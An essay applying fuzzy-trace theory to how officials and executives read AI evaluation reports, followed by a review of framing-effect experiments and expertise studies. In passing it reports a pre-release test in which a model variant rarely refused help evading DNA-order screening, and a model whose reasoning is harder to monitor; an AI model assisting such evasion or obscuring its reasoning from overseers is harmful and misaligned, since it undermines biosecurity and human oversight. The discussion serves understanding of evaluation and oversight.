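# Fuzzy-trace theory and how non-expert decision-makers read AI evaluation reports

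## Evaluation reports, the people who decide on them, and fuzzy-trace theory

Fuzzy-trace theory is a psychological theory of how people remember information, reason about it and make decisions. It holds that someone who reads a message stores both its exact words or numbers and its bottom-line meaning, and that adults usually base their decisions on the meaning. An evaluation report gives the results of tests of an AI system's capabilities or risks. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, publish one with each major model. Many of the people who must act on these reports are non-expert decision-makers, meaning officials or executives who have no training in AI evaluation but are often experts in another field, such as law or medicine.

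Here is an invented entry of the kind such a reader meets:

> The model answered 62% of 200 questions correctly on the laboratory troubleshooting test (95% confidence interval 55% to 69%). The alert level is 70%. The model does not reach the threshold for stronger safeguards.

The confidence interval is the range of underlying scores consistent with a result from only 200 questions. The entry's verbatim content is its exact numbers and words: the 62, the 55 to 69, the 70 and "does not reach". A minister might conclude that "this model is safe". A chief executive weighing a two-year contract might conclude that "this model is almost over the line, and the next one will be". Each conclusion is a gist, the meaning the entry has for that reader, and contains no numbers. Both conclusions also go further than the entry allows, because a model can stay under one alert level and still be dangerous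 in some other way, and a single score is not evidence of a trend.

### What the reports contain in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a fairly typical evaluation report. The two names refer to one model with two levels of safeguards. The report is more than 200 pages long, begins with a four-page executive summary, and covers subjects from weapons and cybersecurity to the model's welfare.

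The entries that matter most for policy compare the model with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. The company judges that the model falls short of CB-2. Its wording on CB-1 is more certain in the executive summary than in the later sections. The detailed results support only the view that the model "may cross" the threshold, and the findings section describes treating it "conservatively" as if it had. The executive summary states without qualification that the model "has CB-1 capabilities".

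The verdicts are based on scores, which usually appear next to a threshold or comparison that gives them meaning. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable. On a virology test that includes images it scored 0.58, far above the expert average of 0.221. Two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, scored 0.59 and 0.55 on that test. On an older version of it their order is reversed, with Opus 5 at 0.59 and Mythos 5 at 0.56. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, which matters to a reader who only wants to know which model is ahead.

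Other findings come from studies with people. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI system. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and then rate what they get. Anthropic's biology experts gave a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means specific help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. Some evaluators also report a time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

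Some verdicts are given only in words. After incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, would cause catastrophic harm. It called the risk "low rather than very low", and the summary gives no probability for either phrase. The model also scored in the range of concern on a test of whether it could run online influence campaigns, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

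A system card covers one release, so a reader who wants Anthropic's overall view of risk also needs its periodic risk reports, which cover all its models and safeguards together. Outside evaluators also write reports. The research organisation METR (2026) assessed the successor model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and called it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. METR drafted that summary under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text before METR approved it. These terms affect how independent a reader should consider the summary, but a hurried reader will probably skip them.

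OpenAI puts more of the interpretation up front. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists the seven points the company considers most important and refers readers to the full card for the rest. The first is that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI explains in plain language that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Most of the other points are improvements, but the fifth is that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

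### Who reads them, and for which decisions

The developer's leadership first decides whether to release the model at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records that in April 2026 the company chose not to make that model generally available because of its capabilities. Outside findings can also change what a developer releases. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity group's tests on an early variant of OpenAI's model with one layer of safeguards switched off. The variant rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. SecureBio had received access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI released the model on November 17, so someone there had about three weeks to decide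 what the findings meant.

Developers often decide who can access a model separately from whether to release it. Before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to give a group of testers first access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to all users, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Both cost $8 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of text) and $40 per million output tokens. The head of a research hospital would therefore have to decide both whether to buy and whether to apply for Mythos.

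Regulators also read evaluation reports. Anthropic says its compliance framework serves regimes that include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Governments can also act on a model after its release. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software vendor's archive page, access to those two models stopped on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive. The models' system card was 319 pages long.

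Few ministers will read a 319-page report, so many will learn of its findings secondhand. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on the tests behind its ratings for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), published the next day, is a one-minute article that summarizes the card mainly through its ratings, High and Critical.

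Specialists look in the same cards for the evidence behind the ratings, and they do not always find it. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 and found that most of the case depends on weaknesses people saw in red-teaming, such as poor strategic judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the same verdict on the next model but complained that outsiders cannot tell how high the scores would have had to be to reverse it. If a reader this experienced cannot work out how the scores lead to the verdict, an official without the training has little choice but to trust it.

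### The theory and its origin

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory in the 1990s from research on memory and reasoning. Experiments had repeatedly failed to support the natural assumption that people reason better about a problem when they remember its facts better. In some experiments, worse memory for the exact facts went with better reasoning (Reyna, 2012, *A new intuitionism*).

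Fuzzy-trace theory distinguishes two kinds of memory. A verbatim representation is a memory of the exact words, numbers or images as presented. A gist representation is a less precise memory of what the information means to the reader in context. Language researchers had already drawn this distinction, but they assumed that people first take in the wording, then extract the meaning and discard the wording. Reyna and Brainerd proposed that people encode, store, retrieve and forget the two separately and roughly in parallel. Reyna cites evidence that each can occur without the other. People can briefly retain nonsense syllables, which have no meaning, and a word flashed too fast to identify can still speed up the reading of a related word. She is reviewing her own theory here, and often criticizes rival theories harshly. She also acknowledges that no single study tests the whole theory and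 that its support comes from many separate experiments.

A reader usually forms several gists of the same information, at different levels of precision. The coarsest is a categorical gist, which sorts things into kinds, such as some risk or no risk. An ordinal gist ranks things as more or less risky but leaves out the size of the difference. For the virology score of 0.81, a categorical gist would be "over the mark", an ordinal gist would be "lower than on the other task", and the verbatim representation is the figure itself. According to the theory, adults tend to decide using the least precise representation that still separates their options, which is called a fuzzy-processing preference. They may also have more precise memories, but they mostly don't use them.

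Reyna holds that people work from their mental representations of information even when the information is in plain view. If she is right, a chief executive can have the confidence interval in front of them and still base the decision on the gist "nearly over the line".

Fuzzy-trace theory also uses the preference for gist to explain the framing effect, a change in choice when the same outcomes are worded as gains or as losses. For example, a report can describe the same result by saying that a filter blocks 97 of 100 harmful requests or that it lets 3 of 100 through. The first wording suggests "it works" and the second suggests "some get past", so a reader who decides on the gist may approve the product after reading the first and reject it after reading the second.

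A decision-maker can be good at arithmetic and still misunderstand an evaluation report. Fuzzy-trace theory distinguishes getting the gist from numeracy, which is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. Reyna notes that when highly numerate people don't understand what a problem is about, they sometimes calculate a ratio by rote and get a wrong answer. A finance minister could work out that 0.81 exceeds 0.80 by 1.25% without knowing whether the difference is alarming.

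### Two common misreadings

A gist is an interpretation in somebody's head, though people often use the word to mean a short summary. Shortening a text does not give its reader a gist. "CB-1 yes, CB-2 no" is about as short as a summary can get, but it is purely verbatim to a minister who has never met the labels, who can repeat it without knowing what it means. OpenAI's explanation of its Critical rating is many times longer than the one-word rating and much closer to a gist, because it describes what the model can do.

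Two people can also share a figure and differ on the gist. In the September card, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research because the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and because the company saw no sustained doubling, due to AI, in the pace of its own AI progress. In November it decided that a new model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz rejected that decision, pointing to METR's estimate, published a few days earlier, that AI was speeding up research inside the company by about 1.9 times and possibly by as much as 3. One reader can take a factor of 1.9 as still below two, and another as close enough to count as a doubling. Rewriting the summary would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the threshold is for.

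Reyna places intuition among the most advanced forms of thought because it works on gist, and gist depends on understanding. The other misreading is to assume that an official who decides on an impression of a report has not thought hard enough. That assumption comes from better-known default-interventionist theories, which Reyna associates with Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Evans. In those theories, intuition is fast and error-prone, and slower reasoning may or may not correct it. Fuzzy-trace theory also has two kinds of thinking, but they run side by side. Reyna's main evidence for ranking intuition so highly is that some biases that rest on meaning grow stronger between childhood and adulthood. Children, who rely more on the literal numbers, can therefore outperform adults on problems designed to provoke those biases. The theory also predicts that experts rely on gist more than novices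 do.

A gist can still be wrong. Reyna accepts that meaning-based thinking systematically distorts memory and judgement, and the minister who took "does not reach the threshold" to mean "safe" got the gist wrong. The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the mistake came from hasty intuition, the minister should slow down and work through the figures. If fuzzy-trace theory is right, more time with the figures may only produce more careful arithmetic, and the minister instead needs to understand what the alert level was set to detect.

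## How a reader settles on a level of detail, and how well the rule has been tested

The fuzzy-processing preference is specific enough to use as a decision rule. When a reader chooses between two options, it predicts how much of the available detail they will use and often which option they will pick.

The reader starts with categories. For quantities such as deaths, dollars or safeguard failures, the basic categories are "some" and "none". If only one of the options includes the possibility of "none", the reader can tell the options apart and needs nothing finer. If the categories don't distinguish the options, the reader compares them by order, asking which has more. If order doesn't settle the choice either, because one option is better in one respect and worse in another, the reader has to use the exact quantities. This usually means comparing expected values, where an option's expected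 value is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability.

A reader who can tell two options apart still needs a reason to prefer one, and that reason comes from values the reader already holds, such as "no deaths is better than some deaths". According to the theory, people store these values in memory as simple gists and retrieve them most easily when the cue resembles the stored gist. "Someone could die" should therefore bring the value to mind more readily than "a mortality rate of 0.4%". Two readers can agree on the gist of an option and still choose differently because different values come to mind.

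Descriptions of the theory differ on whether readers follow these steps strictly in order. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe readers who begin with categories and turn to more precise representations only when they need them. In *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, Reyna (2018) holds that people process expected value alongside the gist, and that expected value can weaken a preference based on the gist. The difference matters when the categories and the numbers favour different options.

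### The disease problem and the Allais problem

The best-known test case is a problem the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. In the gain frame, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In the loss frame, other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the certain programme, 400 people die, and under the gamble, there is a one-third probability that nobody dies and a two-thirds probability that all 600 do. The average number of survivors is 200 in every case, yet 72% of participants chose the certain programme in the gain frame and 78% chose the gamble in the loss frame.

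Fuzzy-trace theory explains the switch by the categories in each option's gist. In the gain frame, the gist of the certain programme is "some people saved" and the gist of the gamble is "some people saved or nobody saved". The gists differ only in that the gamble might save nobody. Saving some people is better than saving none, so the reader picks the certain programme. In the loss frame, the gist of the certain programme is "some people die" and the gist of the gamble is "nobody dies or some people die". The gamble now includes the better category, "nobody dies", so the reader picks it.

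More precise representations would not have helped the reader choose between the programmes. An ordinal comparison only sets fewer lives saved with more certainty against more lives saved with less, and the expected values are equal. If the gamble could save 630 people instead of 600, its expected value would rise to 210 lives, compared with 200 for the certain programme. Reyna expects this change to weaken the preference for the certain programme in the gain frame, by an amount that depends partly on the reader's numeracy.

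In the disease problem, the categories alone are enough to determine the choice. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in 1953 that shows what happens when the categories tie. People first choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble has an expected value of $1.39 million, but many people take the sure million. Under the fuzzy-trace rule, they are choosing between "some money" and "some money or no money", and the 1% chance of nothing counts against the gamble regardless of its size.

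People then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Both options now have the gist "some money or no money", so that gist can't distinguish them. Reyna says that people therefore compare which amount is larger and pick the chance of $5 million. Many people who preferred the sure $1 million do switch to the riskier option here.

The switch contradicts expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice. Allais created the second choice by replacing an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both original options. Under that theory, making the same change to both options should not affect anyone's preference. In fuzzy-trace theory it does, because both options now include a chance of getting nothing, so that possibility no longer distinguishes them.

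Reyna explains the second choice by the amounts alone, ignoring that 11% is more than 10%. She holds that at the simplest level people represent probabilities as mere possibilities. The formal version of the theory is stricter, and lets people choose by rank order alone only when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect. Here one option offers more money and the other a higher chance of winning, so people have to compare expected values ($500,000 against $110,000). Both methods favor the chance of $5 million, so people's choices in this problem cannot show which method they used.

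### A release decision with invented numbers

Suppose a chief executive can release a new model in either of two configurations, which differ only in their estimated chance of a serious safeguard failure in the first year.

If the estimated chances of failure are 3% and 0%, the reader can choose by category, because one configuration might fail, the other won't, and no failure is better than some failure. The rule gives the same answer for 0.3% against 0% and for 30% against 0%, so the size of the risk makes no difference. In practice, testers can report that they found no failures but can't establish that the chance of one is zero. An executive who reads "none found" as "none" is basing the choice on a category that the testers didn't report.

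If the estimated risks of failure are 3% and 1%, both configurations fall into the same category, "might fail", so the executive can't choose by category. The executive then asks which is less risky and chooses that one. They don't need to notice that one risk is a third of the other, and would make the same choice if the risks were 3% and 2.9%.

Suppose the 3% configuration could be released today, but preparing the safer 1% configuration would cause a delay costing $25 million. The options again differ as some versus none, this time in money. Applied literally, the rule leads a reader to the categorical representation, which favours releasing today. The gist is something like "we're taking a risk either way, so why pay to wait?" An executive could reach that conclusion without considering that the $25 million would reduce the risk from 3% to 1%.

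The executive needs the exact quantities only if both options involve a delay cost. Say the delay costs $5 million for the 3% configuration and $30 million for the 1% configuration. Both options now carry some risk and some cost, so sorting them into categories doesn't separate them. Ranking them doesn't settle the choice either, because the 1% configuration has less risk and the 3% configuration has less delay cost. The executive has to work out expected costs, which requires putting a price on a failure. At $1 billion, the 3% configuration has an expected cost of $35 million ($5 million plus 3% of $1 billion) and the 1% configuration $40 million, so the earlier release is cheaper. At $2 billion, the figures are $65 million and $50 million, so the later release is cheaper. The choice depends on the price of a failure, which safeguard tests do not measure.

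### The formal model

The engineer David Broniatowski worked with Reyna to express the theory mathematically. *Process Modeling of Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty* (Broniatowski and Reyna, 2016) represents every possible outcome as a point on a plane, with the amount on one axis and its probability on the other. A 10% chance of winning nothing is one point, and a 90% chance of winning $250 is another.

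All the outcomes with an amount of zero lie along a single line. A point on that line belongs to the category "no money", but also to the wider plane, which represents "some money". The model assumes that people interpret a point by the category with the fewest dimensions. A line has fewer dimensions than a plane, so in the model people interpret zero as "no money" and both 200 and 600 as "some money".

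A separate ranking represents the reader's values, for instance that some money is better than none. The ranking is partial, meaning it can leave two categories unranked. For example, a reader with no settled view on whether safety matters more than speed would not rank "some risk and no delay" against "no risk and some delay".

The model then compares the options at each level of precision. At the categorical level it uses the value ranking. At the ordinal level, one option wins only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. At the level of exact quantities, which the model calls the interval level, the option with the higher expected value wins. Each level contributes what Broniatowski and Reyna call a vote, equal to −1 for the safer option, +1 for the riskier one and 0 for a tie. If all levels have the same weight, the probability of choosing the riskier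 option is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(aS + b))

Here S is the sum of the votes. The number *a* sets how strongly the votes affect the choice, and *b* is a general taste for risk, which is positive in people who tend to favour risk. In the full model each level can have its own weight. Highly numerate people, for example, seem to rely less on categories and more on exact quantities.

Their worked example is a choice between $180 for sure and a 90% chance of $250. The categorical vote is −1, for the sure $180, because the gamble might pay nothing. The ordinal vote is 0, because the gamble offers more money but less certainty. The last vote is +1, because the gamble's expected value is $225. The votes cancel out, and with *a* at 1 and a slight taste for risk (*b* = 0.25), the model predicts that 56% of people will take the gamble.

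A strict step-by-step reader would have stopped at the categories and taken the $180. The two versions of the theory also give different predictions for the executive who can release today at a 3% risk of failure or pay $25 million to reduce the risk to 1%. If a failure would cost $2 billion, the expected costs are $60 million for releasing today and $45 million for waiting. An executive following the strict rule would still release today. In the voting model, the categories favor releasing today but are canceled out by the exact quantities, which favor waiting, so executives with no particular taste for risk would split about evenly.

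Broniatowski and Reyna tested the model on 88 pairs of problems from published experiments. They compared models by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that is lower, and better, when a model fits the data closely and has few adjustable numbers. Their model scored 13,510 when they estimated *a* and *b* separately for groups that differed in characteristics such as nationality and age, and 13,715 when they used one average value for each. A model in which everybody chooses at random scored 14,987. *A formal model of fuzzy-trace theory* (2018), a longer paper by the same researchers, reports that the model correctly predicted the result for 82 of 88 pairs of gain and loss conditions. This is an impressive record across 16 variations of the problems, though the researchers were testing their own model on existing experiments.

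### What happens without the zero

If the contrast between some and none causes the framing effect, removing the "none" should remove the effect. Researchers test this by deleting one of the gamble's two outcomes from the description, which is called truncating the gamble.

Anton Kühberger and Carmen Tanner ran an influential version in 2010 with 558 people, mostly from the United States and Germany. In one scenario, a disease threatens 12 species of fish. The certain option saves 4 species, and the gamble has a one-third probability of saving all 12 and a two-thirds probability of saving none. When the zero outcome was deleted, participants read only that the gamble had a one-third probability of saving all 12 species. Both options then have the gist "some fish survive", so fuzzy-trace theory predicts no framing effect. When the non-zero outcome was deleted, participants read only that the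 gamble had a two-thirds probability of saving none. This leaves only the contrast between some and none, so the theory predicts a larger effect.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China. The psychologist Michael DeKay included the same three versions, with different scenarios, in a larger experiment on US adults, reported in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026). The table gives the percentage of choices for the gamble in the gain frame, then the loss frame.

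| Version of the problem | Kühberger and Tanner | Zhou and colleagues | DeKay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30 / 61 | 44 / 65 | 24 / 48 |
| Zero outcome deleted | 52 / 48 | 57 / 54 | 37 / 30 |
| Non-zero outcome deleted | 23 / 78 | 31 / 76 | 11 / 82 |

In all three samples, the usual framing effect disappears when the zero outcome is removed, leaving small differences in the opposite direction, while removing the non-zero outcome makes the effect very large.

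These results were hard to explain with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's own account of the framing effect. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life or dollar matters a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, and 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600. The zero outcome adds nothing to the calculation in either frame, because zero multiplied by any weight is zero, so deleting it should not change the framing effect.

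Researchers disagree about how much of prospect theory this rules out. Reyna (2023) argues in *Models of Risky Choice Across Ages, Frames, and Individuals* that truncation disproves the theory's account of how people perceive amounts and probabilities, but she keeps the idea of a reference point, which she considers crucial to her own work. Zhou and colleagues think it would be unwise to reject prospect theory on this evidence, since the theory doesn't specify what people do about information they haven't received. Someone who reads only that there is a one-third probability of saving all 12 species may wonder what happens otherwise, and would then be facing a different problem from the one prospect theory was used to analyze.

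Two further experiments by Zhou and colleagues bear on the choice between the strict rule and the voting model. In one, they varied the gamble's chance of success (25%, 47% or 72%), and the pattern stayed the same. In the other, 906 participants chose between protecting the health of 10 children for certain and a 25% chance of protecting all 32, 40 or 48 children who had the disease. The gamble's expected value was 8, 10 or 12 children. Under the voting model, the vote from exact quantities should move from the certain option to the gamble as expected value rises. But in the standard gain frame, the share choosing the gamble rose only from 44% to 50%, and expected value had no significant effect across the whole experiment. This fits the strict categorical rule somewhat better than a model in which expected value counts for as much as the categories.

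### When both options are complete

The standard disease problem describes both outcomes of the gamble, but it describes what happens to only some of the people under the certain option. In the gain frame, readers learn that 200 people will be saved but not what happens to the other 400. In the loss frame, they learn that 400 people will die but not what happens to the other 200. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* raises the possibility that this omission causes the framing effect.

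Earlier experiments seemed to support that. When researchers completed the certain option, for example by adding that 400 people will not be saved, the framing effect usually disappeared. Fuzzy-trace theory could explain this too. In the gain frame, the certain option's "some saved" still compares well with the gamble's "none saved", but the added "some not saved" compares badly with the gamble's "some saved". These contrasts cancel out, and the same happens in the loss frame. The gist should therefore give the reader no preference in either frame, so the wording should make no difference.

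DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested this more systematically. A description can include only the good side of an option, only the bad side, or both, so a certain option and a gamble can be paired in nine ways in each frame, or 18 in all. The researchers gave these versions to 906 online participants and 521 students, who each made four choices. The framing effect grew or reversed depending on which gain and loss versions were compared, much as fuzzy-trace theory and some of its rivals would predict. But when both options were fully described, a framing effect about half the standard size remained. It was statistically significant in the online sample but not among the students.

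There was good reason to doubt this result, because only 97 participants across the two samples had seen complete descriptions of both options, and the certain option always came first, which can make framing effects larger. DeKay therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 US adults, who were close to census figures on most characteristics but more educated than the population. He randomized the order of the options and assigned far more people to the complete descriptions. The scenarios were a disease, a drought, a financial investment and a wildfire, and the two options in each scenario had the same expected value.

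In the standard version, participants chose the gamble 47.5% of the time in the loss frame and 23.8% in the gain frame. With complete descriptions, the figures were 34.9% and 25.0%. This difference of about ten percentage points, based on nearly 1,900 choices by 477 participants, was significant (p < .001). It appeared whichever option came first and was significant in three of the four scenarios. DeKay also examined all nine comparisons in which the gain and loss descriptions covered the same sides of the options, and found significant framing effects in seven.

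The failure is easy to see in the formal model. The percentages for the standard problem imply that *a* is about 0.53 and *b* about −0.63, so these participants disliked risk in general. This fit doesn't test the model, because two adjustable numbers can fit any two percentages. But when the descriptions are complete, the votes sum to zero and only *b* is left, so the model predicts that 34.7% will choose the gamble in each frame. That is almost exactly right for the loss frame and about ten percentage points too high for the gain frame.

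DeKay isn't certain why earlier researchers missed the effect. Most of them worked outside the United States, and the studies in Broniatowski and Reyna's 2018 review did not use online samples. The simplest explanation is that the earlier studies were too small. They typically had fewer than 100 participants who saw complete descriptions, and a study of that size can easily miss a ten-point difference. Their null results fit fuzzy-trace theory's prediction but were not strong evidence for it.

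### The rival explanations

Two other accounts explain the standard framing effect and the truncation results without relying on a contrast between some and none. Michael Tombu and David Mandel's explicated valence account, proposed in 2015, holds that people respond to whether a description is positive, negative or mixed overall. In the standard gain frame, the certain option is positive and the gamble is mixed, so people choose the certain option. In the loss frame, the certain option is negative, so they prefer the mixed gamble. Deleting the zero outcome from the gamble makes both options positive in the gain frame and both negative in the loss frame, so valence gives people no reason to prefer either one.

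According to the lower-bounding hypothesis, many readers may interpret "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The certain option would then be better than the gamble in the gain frame and worse in the loss frame, so it would be reasonable to choose the certain option in the first and the gamble in the second. Reyna and her colleagues responded by training participants to fill in the missing half of each description, and they still found framing effects. DeKay concludes from the research as a whole that this ambiguity may be enough to produce a framing effect but doesn't seem to be necessary.

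In their original forms, both accounts also predict no framing effect when the descriptions are complete. A complete option gives both the good and the bad outcomes in either frame, and it leaves no room to read a number as "at least" that many. The replication therefore counts against both accounts as much as against fuzzy-trace theory.

DeKay compared eight versions of the three accounts on all 18 descriptions, using the same kind of score as Broniatowski and Reyna, where lower is better. All eight predicted a good deal of the variation in people's choices. Three were versions of fuzzy-trace theory, because its published statements don't fully specify how people compare "400 people will not be saved" with "no people will be saved". The version that follows those statements most closely implies that saving nobody is better than leaving some people unsaved, which DeKay reasonably finds odd.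 It scored 7,750, the worst of the eight. A version with the more natural ranking scored 7,581, which was better than the 7,619 scored by DeKay and Dou's preferred model from 2024, a numerical form of the explicated valence account.

The ranking of these models depends on whether each one gets a separate term for any effect of the frame that its own mechanism leaves unexplained. The scores above come from models without that term. With it, the 2024 model and the better version of fuzzy-trace theory are practically level (7,556 and 7,557), and a version of the lower-bounding hypothesis comes first by a very small margin. The comparison without the term is stricter and seems fairer for theories that claim to explain framing, and fuzzy-trace theory does respectably in it.

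Only one model, a revised explicated valence account, explained the effect with complete descriptions, and it had the best score in the stricter comparison (7,527). In this model, some negative descriptions are more negative than others. For example, "400 people will not be saved" is less negative than "no people will be saved". DeKay estimated from the data how much weaker such negations are, and got a factor of 0.61. As a result, a completely described certain option is still slightly positive in the gain frame and slightly negative in the loss frame. The model predicts a framing effect 39% as large as the standard one, and the observed effect was about 42% as large in percentage points.

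This model had some advantages, because DeKay devised it himself, did not preregister it, and fitted its extra number to the same choices it had to explain. But with the same number, the model again beat every version of fuzzy-trace theory on the two samples from 2024 and left no significant framing effect unexplained, which makes a lucky fit less likely.

Reyna's group does not appear to have published a direct reply. In a 2025 article on plea bargaining, Reyna extended fuzzy-trace theory to cover ambiguous options and whether outcomes are positive or negative. DeKay cites this extension as having a similar ranking of negations and zero outcomes. A similar ranking did not save the version of the theory he tested, because the opposing contrasts still cancelled out when the descriptions were complete.

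### What is left of the categorical prediction

The categorical rule is too strong if taken to predict what each reader will do, as the standard problem already shows. In DeKay's loss frame, only the gamble offered a chance that nobody would die, yet participants chose the certain option 52.5% of the time. The contrast between some and none made the gamble more popular, but not the majority choice. The evidence is therefore much better suited to predicting how the share of people choosing each option will shift than to predicting what one person will choose, such as the executive comparing a 3% chance of failure with 0%.

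The results with complete descriptions also weaken the idea that wording matters only when it changes a category. DeKay suggests that fuzzy-trace theory and its relatives should become more continuous, to allow for descriptions that are somewhat positive or very negative. An evaluation report could give a complete description of the filter that blocks 97 of 100 harmful requests by always adding that it lets 3 through. By analogy with these experiments, that should reduce the effect of the wording but might not remove it. This is only an analogy because the filter example describes a single product, and Reyna treats that kind of framing as related to the framing of risky choices but distinct from it.

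The participants in these experiments were also mostly students and members of online panels making hypothetical choices, although Reyna's group has found even larger framing effects among intelligence agents. Most of the problems gave both options the same expected value, so the exact quantities gave no reason to prefer either one. Someone deciding on a release will rarely face options so evenly matched. Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can ignore a 20% difference in expected value, but it doesn't show what they would do if one option were five or ten times better.

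## How expertise changes the meaning a reader finds

Reyna holds that adults rely more on gist as they go from novice to expert in a field, much as children do as they grow up. Fuzzy-trace theory thus predicts roughly the opposite of what people often assume, which is that experts decide on the details while everybody else settles for the gist. An expert knows more details than a novice and can usually recall them, but tends to base decisions on a simple category, such as "this patient can't go home", and needs the knowledge to pick the right one.

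Reyna and Ellis (1994), in *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making*, gave framing problems to preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders. The younger children focused on differences in quantity and showed no framing effect, but the older ones did. If framing effects come from relying on gist, and that reliance keeps growing with experience, professionals who make risky decisions should be more sensitive to wording than students are.

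### Intelligence agents and accountants

Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014) tested this on US intelligence agents in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*. They gave agents, college students and other adults 30 problems like the disease problem, worded as gains and as losses. The wording affected the agents' choices more than the students', and the agents were also more confident. The other adults were generally about as biased by the wording as the students, sometimes more so, but less biased than the agents. When the researchers altered the problems to test the theory's explanation, the students looked as biased as the agents. This suggests that the groups differed in how they read the problems.

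According to Jarrett (2013), in *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students*, the study included 63 students, 54 college-educated adults and 36 people from the intelligence agency, of whom 16% (about six) were administrative staff. The 36 were volunteers from a single agency and had worked there for seven years on average, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Spooky Judgments*. Thirty problems each are enough to measure one person's sensitivity to wording fairly well, but 36 people are a small sample of a profession. Agents also differ from students in who applies for the job, whom the agency hires and how it trains them, so experience may not explain the difference in results. The participants made hypothetical choices between options already summarised for them, and did not have to read a report and work out what a finding meant.

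A larger study found a less dramatic result. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) compared 259 certified public accountants with 648 students. The accountants averaged about 11 years of experience, and their training covers expected value. Each participant answered one problem about a disease and one about business, with one worded as gains and the other as losses. Students chose the gamble 30% of the time for gains and 65% for losses, while accountants chose it 42% and 78% of the time. The gap was 35 percentage points for students and 36 for accountants, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .85). The accountants were somewhat more confident (an average of 3.33 on a five-point scale, against 3.09), mostly because they felt surer of their answers to the problems worded as losses.

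Reyna and colleagues count this as support for fuzzy-trace theory, which predicts that experts will show framing effects despite their skill with numbers. The result does count against the idea that professional training protects people from framing. But if reliance on gist grows with expertise, the accountants should have shown a larger framing effect than the students, at least on the business problem, and they didn't. Both groups showed slightly less framing on the business problem than on the disease problem, and the drop was about the same size in each. The accountants' numeracy could have offset a stronger preference for gist, but the study didn't separate the two. There is therefore decent support for the claim that wording affects experts, but the claim that it affects them more than novices depends heavily on 36 people from one agency.

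### Physicians and better-informed gist

Medical cases are more useful than framing problems for comparing an expert's gist with a novice's. Framing problems can't show which gist is better informed, because their two options usually have the same expected value and neither is the right answer. Reyna and Lloyd (2006), in *Physician Decision Making and Cardiac Risk*, asked groups of students and physicians with differing knowledge of the subject to judge nine hypothetical patients at three levels of cardiac risk. Reyna cites this study to support her claim that becoming an expert resembles growing from a child into an adult.

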